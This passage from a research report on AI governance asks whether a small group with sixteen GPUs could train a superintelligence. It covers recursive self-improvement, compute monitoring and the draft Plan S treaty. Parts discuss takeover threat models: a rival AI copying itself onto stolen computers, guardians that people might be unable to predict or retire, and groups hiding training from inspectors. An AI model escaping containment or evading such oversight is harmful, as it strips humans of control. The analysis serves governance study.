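γ is the weight of compute relative to labour. Above σ = 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1 they are complements, and whichever is scarcer sets a ceiling.

Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, and a team gets a hundred times more research labour but no extra chips. With σ = 2.58, its output rises about 35-fold. With σ = 0.5, its output almost doubles, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With σ = 0, its output doesn't rise.

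Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from companies' spending. Between 2014 and 2024, compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they got σ = 2.58, which would favor a clever team with few chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate supports the opposite conclusion. It counts near-frontier experiments instead of FLOP, because researchers may need experiments nearly as big as the models they want to improve. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each FLOP got cheaper. The resulting estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is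 zero, more thinking produces no additional progress without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which makes the second estimate less reliable than the first. But the first is also doubtful, because taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right thing to count.

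For a small group, "near-frontier" would mean something different, because its own final run is small. If the method needed the full 2×10^23 FLOP, the group could make one attempt a year. If it could judge ideas from runs a thousandth of that size, it could make a thousand attempts a year, each taking under nine hours. And if the method needed only 2×10^22 FLOP, as Byrnes's thousandfold reduction implies, the group could make ten full-size attempts a year or ten thousand small ones. A method that needs less compute also takes less compute to search for, so people who believe a very efficient method exists have some reason to think a small team could find it.

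Small tests can be used to find a good idea only if the idea improves results at small scale. The transformer did, but the Chinchilla correction made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP, so someone testing at that scale would have discarded it.

### A public search on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s, is the best evidence of what people can find for very little money. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 86 seconds. The latest record found for this report is 77.34 seconds in June 2026, listed in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a page of posts by Yiping Wang. A project using AI to do AI research set it, beating the previous best of 79.7 seconds. Training became 35 times faster in two years.

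Each attempt costs about 60 cents if it runs at the record pace and an H100 rents for $3.44 an hour, the price Gundlach uses. Sixteen H100s could complete about 800,000 such runs in a year.

Most of the improvement up to March 2026 came from existing ideas. Techniques that contestants took directly from published papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted for a factor of 3, and techniques they invented for only 1.6. But the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted one of the inventions, the Muon optimiser, a rule for turning errors into parameter adjustments that first appeared in the third record. An unpaid contest, on hardware too small to be noticed under any treaty, therefore produced a method that works in models thousands of times larger.

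AI systems can now do this kind of search. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, worked on one track of the contest. Contestants in this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change little besides the optimiser and a few settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using roughly 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Their best run needed 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

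A small group with sixteen chips could do the same in about five weeks, and would need only the expertise to set up the agents. But the agents used 10,000 runs to save 2% of the steps. Closing a 2,500-fold gap would take almost 400 compounded savings of that size, and nobody expects a single component to yield that many.

Some of the techniques behind speedrun records also won't work in larger models. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, considers some of the innovations unlikely to scale. A learning-rate schedule can suit a model with 124 million parameters and fail in one with a billion, and a contestant who wants the record has no reason to care. Gundlach calls such techniques hacks rather than progress, and he found slightly larger gains in the smaller models. A few records came from cutting the time spent on starting up and loading data, which is a large share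 of a 77-second speedrun but would be negligible in a training run that lasts a year. A group's final run would be about 800,000 times larger than a speedrun, and only then would the group find out which of its techniques still worked.

### When AI does the research

A group could have more research labour than it has people, if AI did the research. Better methods would then make better AI researchers, who would find better methods. Whether that loop speeds up or dies out depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement as

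dA/dt = θ × A^φ × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. φ (phi) captures whether past progress makes the next idea easier or harder to find, and λ (lambda) how much effort goes to waste when more researchers work in parallel. The two combine into a single number:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

If research inputs grow at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Davidson therefore estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs.

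Once AI does all the research, research effort rises with A. The equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate rises over time if φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, then r = 1.4 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.35 instead, r = 0.7 and each doubling takes 11% more time. Davidson's chart of the model assumes no new hardware after AI takes over the research. In it, progress rises steeply within five to eight months if r is above the threshold and fades if r is below it.

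Small changes in the measured rate of progress can move r from above 1 to below it. If research inputs grow 2.5× a year, an efficiency gain of 3× a year gives r = ln(3) / ln(2.5), or 1.2. A gain of 2.2× a year, the rate in the speedrun with better data included, gives 0.86. Scale dependence inflates measured efficiency gains and therefore r, though Davidson thinks the effect on r is slight.

All of this assumes that effort rises with A. If compute and labour are complements, extra AI researchers soon have no experiments to run, and effort stops rising. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then accelerate only if φ were greater than 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three compute shortages that could weaken the loop: too little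 for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for the final training run. A group with sixteen chips would face all three at once, because a chip running AI researchers can't be used at the same time to test what they propose.

The loop also starts more slowly for a small actor. Suppose λ = 0.5 and research effort is proportional to chips. A company with 100,000 H100s then makes progress about 80 times as fast as a group with sixteen. If the company doubles efficiency in three months, the group needs about twenty years to do the same, and even an r well above 1 would take a very long time to have a noticeable effect. A group can avoid this delay by buying access to a company's AI or copying published methods, but not if it works in isolation.

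### The bend in OpenAI's curve

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside companies that have plenty of chips. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis of 13 models. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year, and since February it has been falling by 14% a year.

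AI-assisted research is one explanation. OpenAI's models now write code and run experiments, and pretraining is a natural place for that to pay off.

gw's explanation, delayed scaling, needs no help from AI. Greg Brockman had described the model that OpenAI released around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time, and the bend in the curve falls almost exactly there. gw also notes that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for one or two of the three-to-four-month training runs that outsiders consider normal. On this account people did most of the research.

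Measurement could account for part of the factor of seven. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so GPT-4o would look worse next to GPT-4 than it was, and the trend before 2026 would look flatter than it was. Correcting for this would shrink the factor of seven, but it couldn't remove a fall that happened two years after the switch. OpenAI also concedes that its sample of unseen code is small.

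Two indices of overall capability have stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss has not, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a better pretrained model may not gain as much from thinking at length. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, one of the largest advances of the period and largely the result of reinforcement learning.

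The delayed-scaling explanation seems the best supported for OpenAI, since it predicts both the size of the jump and its date. Unlike the AI-assisted research explanation, it also predicts that the loss should return to roughly its old slope once OpenAI has used up its backlog. There is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell whether this is happening.

Anthropic offers a second case. METR investigated the company with unusual access and found that its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold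 for dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its author still adds to, makes the strongest objection. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody credited AI agents for that because agents were still poor. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so both may have done so for the same reason, with Anthropic a year behind. If nostalgebraist is right, the figure of two isn't evidence about AI doing research.

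Davidson is more persuaded by METR. He separates three links in the loop: whether better AI supplies more research labour, whether more labour leads to more research effort, and whether more effort leads to better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger, but the evidence for the second, the one that matters to a group without chips, has barely changed. Anthropic's speed-up suggests that extra labour has some use, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace, and Anthropic has far more compute for experiments than any group that could hide. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next year, though Anthropic blacked out its analysis of several possible ones.

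Google's statements are harder to reconcile. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but says some parts of the work are becoming automated while people stay involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

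Both statements can be true. AI may do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, if the remaining problems get harder or people remain the slowest step. The statements were also made several weeks apart. But a company has reasons to sound calm in a safety report and excited in an interview. The report deserves more weight because only it includes measurements.

### A proof on the third day

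Mathematics offers small teams a better precedent than machine learning does. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

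Specialists had worked on the problem for years, but a company without a frontier laboratory's resources found the answer within days. Could someone find a training method the same way?

The main difference between finding a proof and finding a training method is how researchers check an answer. A proof checker goes through a proof step by step and accepts or rejects it, usually on an ordinary computer, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and discard every bad one with very little computation. To check a training method, researchers have to train a model with it and see how well the model does, and the result at one scale suggests but doesn't guarantee what will happen at the next.

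Thirteen of Barnett's 36 training innovations, including FlashAttention, perform a calculation that is mathematically equivalent to the old one, so an AI could prove on paper that the result is the same. These innovations save time and memory, or let more chips work together, but because they leave the trained model unchanged, they don't help it learn more from the same number of operations. The faster ways of multiplying matrices do save operations, and an AI did find those by proof, but they are useful only for impractically large matrices.

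A compact insight would be a claim that a certain rule learns more from the same experience. Whether that is true depends on what text, images and the physical world are like, and no theory yet predicts the answer well enough to replace a test. Byrnes is counting on such a theory, since he expects the decisive idea to come from understanding the cortex. An AI that can settle in three days a question that specialists could not might help with the theory too, for example by working out what a proposed learning rule can and can't learn before anyone trains a model with it.

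The lack of a proof checker also matters less if tests need little compute. Sixteen H100s could run all the experiments behind the transformer in less than two hours. If AI is good at choosing which ideas to test, a few hundred tests of that size might be enough, and the same GPUs could run them in a few weeks. The public evidence so far points the other way, since Prime Intellect's agents made thousands of runs for small gains. However, they were tuning one component under tight rules and had not been asked to find a new way to learn. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

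Physical Superintelligence relied on Anthropic for this discovery. Its system ran on a non-public model that Anthropic, a frontier company, let the startup use and could have withdrawn at any time. A team without that permission would have had to use commercially available models. Anthropic also paid the largest computing bill involved, for training the model. The case shows that a small team can make a major discovery with a frontier company's help, but not that it can make one in secret.

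Open-weight models would free a group from that dependence. A model that uses 10^11 parameters for each token needs about 2×10^11 FLOP to produce one, so in theory sixteen H100s could produce 32,000 tokens a second. Real systems produce far fewer because they spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a tenth of the theoretical rate, the chips could run around 60 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. They would make a respectable research team that no company could switch off. But they would be weaker researchers than the ones that proved the conjecture, and running them would occupy every chip the group had.

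The group could instead keep its own chips for experiments and pay a company for AI models to do the thinking, as Prime Intellect did with Codex and Claude Code. This is probably the most effective arrangement, but it is also the riskiest for a group that wants to keep its work secret. Companies can refuse customers, train their models to decline certain kinds of research, and in many cases read customers' prompts and the models' answers. If a model found a way to train a superintelligence on two servers, the company that supplied it might learn of the method the same day the group did.

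## Whether the discoverer could rival better-equipped actors

A company that learned of the method on the same day could try it on thousands of times as many chips. So even if a group can build a superintelligence on two servers, somebody else may already have a stronger one or may soon build one. The group would then have little power over anyone, unless even a weaker superintelligence can do irreparable harm.

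### Cheaper training helps everyone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget reaches a higher level, so the biggest spenders improve too. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which almost anyone could afford. But someone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could buy 200 times as much training.

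These prices partly reflect cheaper chips, but a better method has the same two effects on a fixed number of chips. Suppose somebody publishes one that cuts training compute 1,000-fold:

| | Small group | Company with Grok 4's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute available (FLOP) | 2×10^23 | 5×10^26 | 2,500 |
| Equivalent with the old methods (FLOP) | 2×10^26 | 5×10^29 | 2,500 |

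The method raises the group's effective compute from near GPT-3's level to a little below Grok 4's. It raises the company's by the same factor, to about 500 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. The company can also work much faster, since a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips could repeat the group's year-long run in 33 minutes. If the method's advantage grew with the size of the run, as the transformer's did, the ratio of the company's effective compute to the group's would be even larger.

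Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Their basic model assumes that every developer gets each improvement at the same time, which would be false if a group hid its discovery. It also assumes that nobody limits what the largest developers may train, which would be false under a treaty restricting training.

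### Keeping the method secret

A secret method that cut the compute needed for training 1,000-fold would still leave the group behind. Its training run would take a year, and without a treaty the companies could keep increasing their own training compute. If that compute kept growing fivefold a year, the group's disadvantage would grow from 5,000-fold, measured against GPT-6 Astra, to 25,000-fold by the time it finished, even if the companies' methods did not improve.

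Secrets about training last for a while. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that frontier developers had largely stopped publishing their methods, which now spread through leaks, staff changing employers and other people having the same idea. A handful of people can probably keep a secret better than a company with thousands of employees. But they would find it hard to use a superintelligence for anything large without revealing that it exists. Companies would then know that a much cheaper method was possible, which would help them look for it, and they could test hundreds of guesses while the group was training its next model.

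A guardian superintelligence would be even harder to surprise, because it would be far better than people at research and might well have found the method before the group did. Goertzel's version would also have access to worldwide surveillance.

### Diminishing returns to compute

A small group could also catch up if extra compute eventually stopped making much difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen to language models. They start from a scaling law for pretraining loss:

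loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is training compute, adjusted for better methods, and 1.7 is the floor. They then imagine a developer who spends $1,000 on a new model every year, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. A frontier company begins with the same budget but raises it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that get 1.4 times cheaper each year and methods that get 2.8 times more efficient, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the company. After t years, the gap in loss is:

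gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The gap rises to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor, even though the company's lead in compute keeps growing. The timing depends on the scaling law, and with the flatter curve that Kaplan's team measured in 2020, the gap would take about ten years to peak.

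On the same curve, the small group's loss is 0.18 higher than the company's before the 1,000-fold saving. After both adopt the method, it is only 0.06 higher, although the company still has 2,500 times as much compute. However, the part of the loss above the floor remains 3.4 times as large for the group as for the company.

Which of these comparisons matters depends on what people want from the AI, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up to *Meek Models* that shares three of its authors. If the measure has a ceiling, like an exam score, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no ceiling, the gap generally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), which rises by only 0.7 when C goes from 10^23 to 10^46 FLOP.

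Suppose a task has many steps, and the AI fails if it gets any of them wrong. The group's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the company's on about 0.3%, the same ratio of 3.4. On a 20-step task, the group's model succeeds 82% of the time and the company's 94%. If both then cut their mistakes tenfold, their success rates rise to 98% and 99.4%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But the company's model can still manage tasks more than three times as long. The longest task each can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693 for the group's model, and from 233 to about 2,330 for the company's.

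A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat people. But when two chess programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. A conflict between two superintelligences would be more like a match between programs, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that the larger model may keep winning such contests even when its absolute lead is tiny.

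*Meek Models* also makes an exception for adversarial settings, and leaves open whether its argument covers models that learn from reinforcement learning or from text they produce themselves. That restriction is serious here because the floor of 1.7 is a limit on predicting human writing, and a superintelligence would by definition do things that no human writer can. In the paper's model, the small developer also gets better chips every year, which a limit fixed in H100-equivalents would prevent. The argument is good evidence that today's useful abilities will spread widely, but it gives a small group little reason to expect parity with a stronger superintelligence.

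### When large actors hold back

A treaty that caps training runs removes the performance effect but not the access effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is only five times what sixteen chips can do in a year. A group with sixteen chips and a secret method that cuts the compute needed sixfold could therefore spend a year training a better model than anyone who obeys the treaty could train from scratch.

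The group would not lead the world, because companies would still have the models they trained before the treaty. To surpass those models, it would still need the few-thousand-fold saving. But nobody would be extending their lead while it worked, so the group could take three or even five years.

Pilz and colleagues saw the same problem with voluntary pauses. If the leading developers stop because a capability is too dangerous, cheaper training still lets a growing number of others reach it. The researchers think a long pause might need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of computing, and that even this might not be enough.

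Members of the coalition could break their own cap in an emergency. They would still have the big data centres, and once they knew the method, they could complete a training run the size of the group's in less than an hour. But they would then be training a superintelligence in a hurry, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

The same difficulty applies to a guardian whose builders deliberately limited it, as Goertzel proposed for his AI Nanny. If its abilities stay fixed, every published improvement in training brings other developers closer to it, and a group with the right method could pass it. Its builders would have to let it keep improving, or at least let it adopt a better method once it learned that someone else had one. Either would make it safer against rivals, but people would be less sure they could predict its behavior or retire it at the end of its term.

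### When a fixed level of capability is enough

A small group could be dangerous without rivaling better-equipped actors. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms depend mainly on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, the danger remains even if someone else has a better model.

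Some of these thresholds may already be within a small group's reach. For example, Pilz and colleagues say that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under five hours. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but similar programs could help design a weapon.

A stronger AI may be able to protect people from a weaker one in some fields but not in others. In computer security, the defender's model can find and repair flaws before the attacker's model finds them. In biology, a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. A defending AI that relied only on greater capability could therefore still lose where attack is easier than defence. It would have to stop the attack earlier, for instance by controlling laboratory equipment and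 screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Pilz and colleagues recommend to governments.

The group might not control its superintelligence either. Fogelson and colleagues note that people disagree about which system matters most when many are powerful. If a single system with bad goals is enough for catastrophe, safety depends on the worst system. If well-behaved systems can contain a bad one, safety depends more on the average system. A guardian only works if containment does, and containment is more likely to work if the rival system is confined to two servers. A rival that could copy itself onto rented or stolen computers would soon have far more than sixteen chips.

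### Sixty copies against millions

A frontier company can run far more copies of its AI than a small group can. A group with 16 H100s can run around 60 copies of a large language model at a useful speed. At the same rate, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in Colossus 2 could run over five million. The ratio would be the same for a brain-like AI. If each mind needs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second, the group could run 6 to 64 at human speed, and Colossus 2 could run 600,000 to six million.

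Numbers can also make up for quality. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reports research suggesting that a tenfold increase in the inference compute spent on a task often helps as much as a 3-fold to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. He offers a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A small group could also use more inference compute per problem, but it could then run fewer copies of its model. Using the compute for all 60 copies on one problem would help about as much as 18 times more training compute, but would leave the group with one more capable copy instead of 60 ordinary ones.

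An opponent with Colossus 2 has about 94,000 times as much inference compute as the group. If it used all of that on one problem, the rule implies a gain equivalent to about 3,000 times more training compute, enough to roughly cancel a secret 3,000-fold saving without knowing the method. Extrapolating this far is doubtful, since Ord warns that many techniques stop helping beyond some amount of inference, and the widest range he cites, from OpenAI's o3, is a factor of 10,000. Extra inference also helps most when answers are easy to check. Still, it gives a large company or a guardian a fallback if its models are no longer the best.

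Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares an Anthropic model trained to reason with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. On hard mathematics problems, the training added 6 percentage points with reasoning of equal length, and reasoning up to 30 times longer added another 28. Over three tests, longer reasoning accounted for between 63% and 92% of the improvement. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

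Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that newer models use more compute partly because they take on bigger jobs, which would also take a person longer. It would count as inference scaling only a rise in the AI's cost relative to a human's cost for the same job. That seems the better measure of whether AI labour is getting expensive, but a group with two servers can run only a fixed number of operations per day, and big jobs use up that capacity regardless of what a person would charge.

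The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what each model cost to run on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price anyone charged for them, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it rests on so little data that prices might not have fallen at all. The paper puts the overall trend at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

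Only part of that would help a group with fixed hardware. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which hosts can't mark up by much because many firms can offer them, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. That left an improvement of about 3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions. Tadepalli notes that this is close to the usual estimate for pretraining. At that rate, the group could go from running 60 copies to 180 after a year and 540 after two, if the model's ability stayed the same.

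By contrast, the cost of running whichever model held the record on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer. At that rate, chips that can run 60 copies of today's best model would run 20 or fewer of next year's. If the first superintelligences continue this trend, a small group might train one but be able to run only a single slow copy. A method that drastically cut running costs as well as training costs would avoid this, and Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be such a method.

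### People, data and a head start from open models

A small group would also be short of people and data. Pilz and colleagues mention that the largest developers attract many of the best researchers, and that whoever controls scarce, high-quality data could gain a large advantage. The data shortage matters less for a method that learns from little data. The shortage of people also matters less if the method runs on two servers, because much of the skill in frontier training goes into making thousands of chips work together.

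A small group's most serious shortage may be time for testing. A large developer can train several versions of a system, compare them and discard any that behave strangely. A group whose training run takes a year has only one version, and a strong reason to use it immediately if it fears that someone else is close to succeeding. Caution also slows large developers, and Pilz and colleagues warn that putting safety first could narrow those developers' lead.

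Open-weight models make up for some of this, because their developers have already paid for the data, experts and computing. They are now close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of the year, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as slightly wider than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

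The lag is longer for hacking, an ability that a group in conflict with a guardian or a government would badly want. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the true gap is probably wider.

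A well-equipped follower can match an earlier model with much less compute. In Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, about the same as the 147 Grok 4 scored half a year earlier, and it used roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. This is an example of the access effect, but training Kimi K2.5 still required 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which would take 29 years on sixteen H100s.

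The group might be able to run a model but not fully retrain it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, just fits into the memory of sixteen H100s. Retraining all of it by standard methods would take more than ten times as much memory, so the group could adjust only a small part of it. Ord adds that open-weight models become less useful to people with few chips as more of the models' ability comes from long reasoning, because users have to supply the computing power for that reasoning.

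A treaty would stop the release of better open models, but it would also stop frontier development. The group would start with a model three to seven months behind the best public ones, and it would not fall further behind as long as everyone else obeyed the treaty.

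## How monitoring could respond to cheaper training

If a compact insight would let someone train a superintelligence on sixteen chips, governments would have to keep people from finding or sharing it, because chip counts would show nothing unusual. If capability depends on scale, governments mostly need to keep inspecting large clusters. If training gets cheaper every year, they have to slow the improvement in training methods or tighten compute limits as fast as those methods improve. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to cover all three cases.

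### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, and people now often call it Plan S. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives it as one of two examples of a deal that the United States should try to negotiate with China. Each of the two countries would have a veto on an executive council, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training that would take, so the drafters chose low limits:

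| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts a little below the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, so some existing models would exceed the limit. The drafters compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

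The last row deals with open-weight models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. No treaty can recall the ones people have already downloaded, but it can forbid large changes to them. Sixteen H100s would need six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, so a small group could break this rule much sooner than the ban on new models.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and destroy broken ones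 only under supervision.

The drafters think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own. For clusters between sixteen and 10,000, the treaty would depend on domestic authorities, who can require owners to report, search sales records and interview technicians. The drafters admit it would be hard to show that a government wasn't sabotaging its own search. A group can also spread its computing over many sites, which weakens any per-site limit.

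Countries that refuse to join would face export controls and sanctions, and coalition members could go further and disrupt a project trying to build a superintelligence.

### Why chip limits fail without research limits

Scher and colleagues argue that if a treaty restricted only training compute, better methods would keep raising capability. If methods improve 3× a year, the rate they take from Ho and colleagues, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks by two-thirds each year.

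The drafters also worry that another idea like the transformer might come with little warning. They credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. That figure may be too low for large runs, where Gundlach and colleagues' curves put the advantage at hundreds or thousands of times. An approach other than deep learning might also succeed. The drafters expect it would need far less hardware, and they say the agreement would not be robust to it.

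The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, along with research that would undermine verification. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check approved training runs, in which developers could use only techniques on an official list. If inspectors found an unlisted technique in the code, it would probably mean that somebody had done forbidden research.

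### Lowering the limits every year

The technical body could also keep lowering the limits. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could block that approval.

If methods improve 3× a year, the limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. After about four years, it would be down to the computing power of a single top gaming card. It would reach that point in two years at 10× a year, and in almost ten at the 1.6× a year that Gundlach found in the speedrun with fixed data. The threshold above which training runs are banned would have to fall just as fast. At 3× a year, it would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years, and every run that now needs approval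 would then be illegal.

Scher and colleagues don't regard this as a solution. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. Setting the limit is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing how good the best methods are. The technical body would learn something by testing the models from approved runs. But a group with a secret method wouldn't submit its run for approval, so the limit could only follow the progress that inspectors know about.

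Growth in computing, by contrast, can be a reason to raise thresholds. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the training compute of frontier systems has been doubling about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who wants to single out the few largest developers has reason to raise the threshold over time, but one who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to lower it as training needs less compute.

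### Building the monitor into the chip

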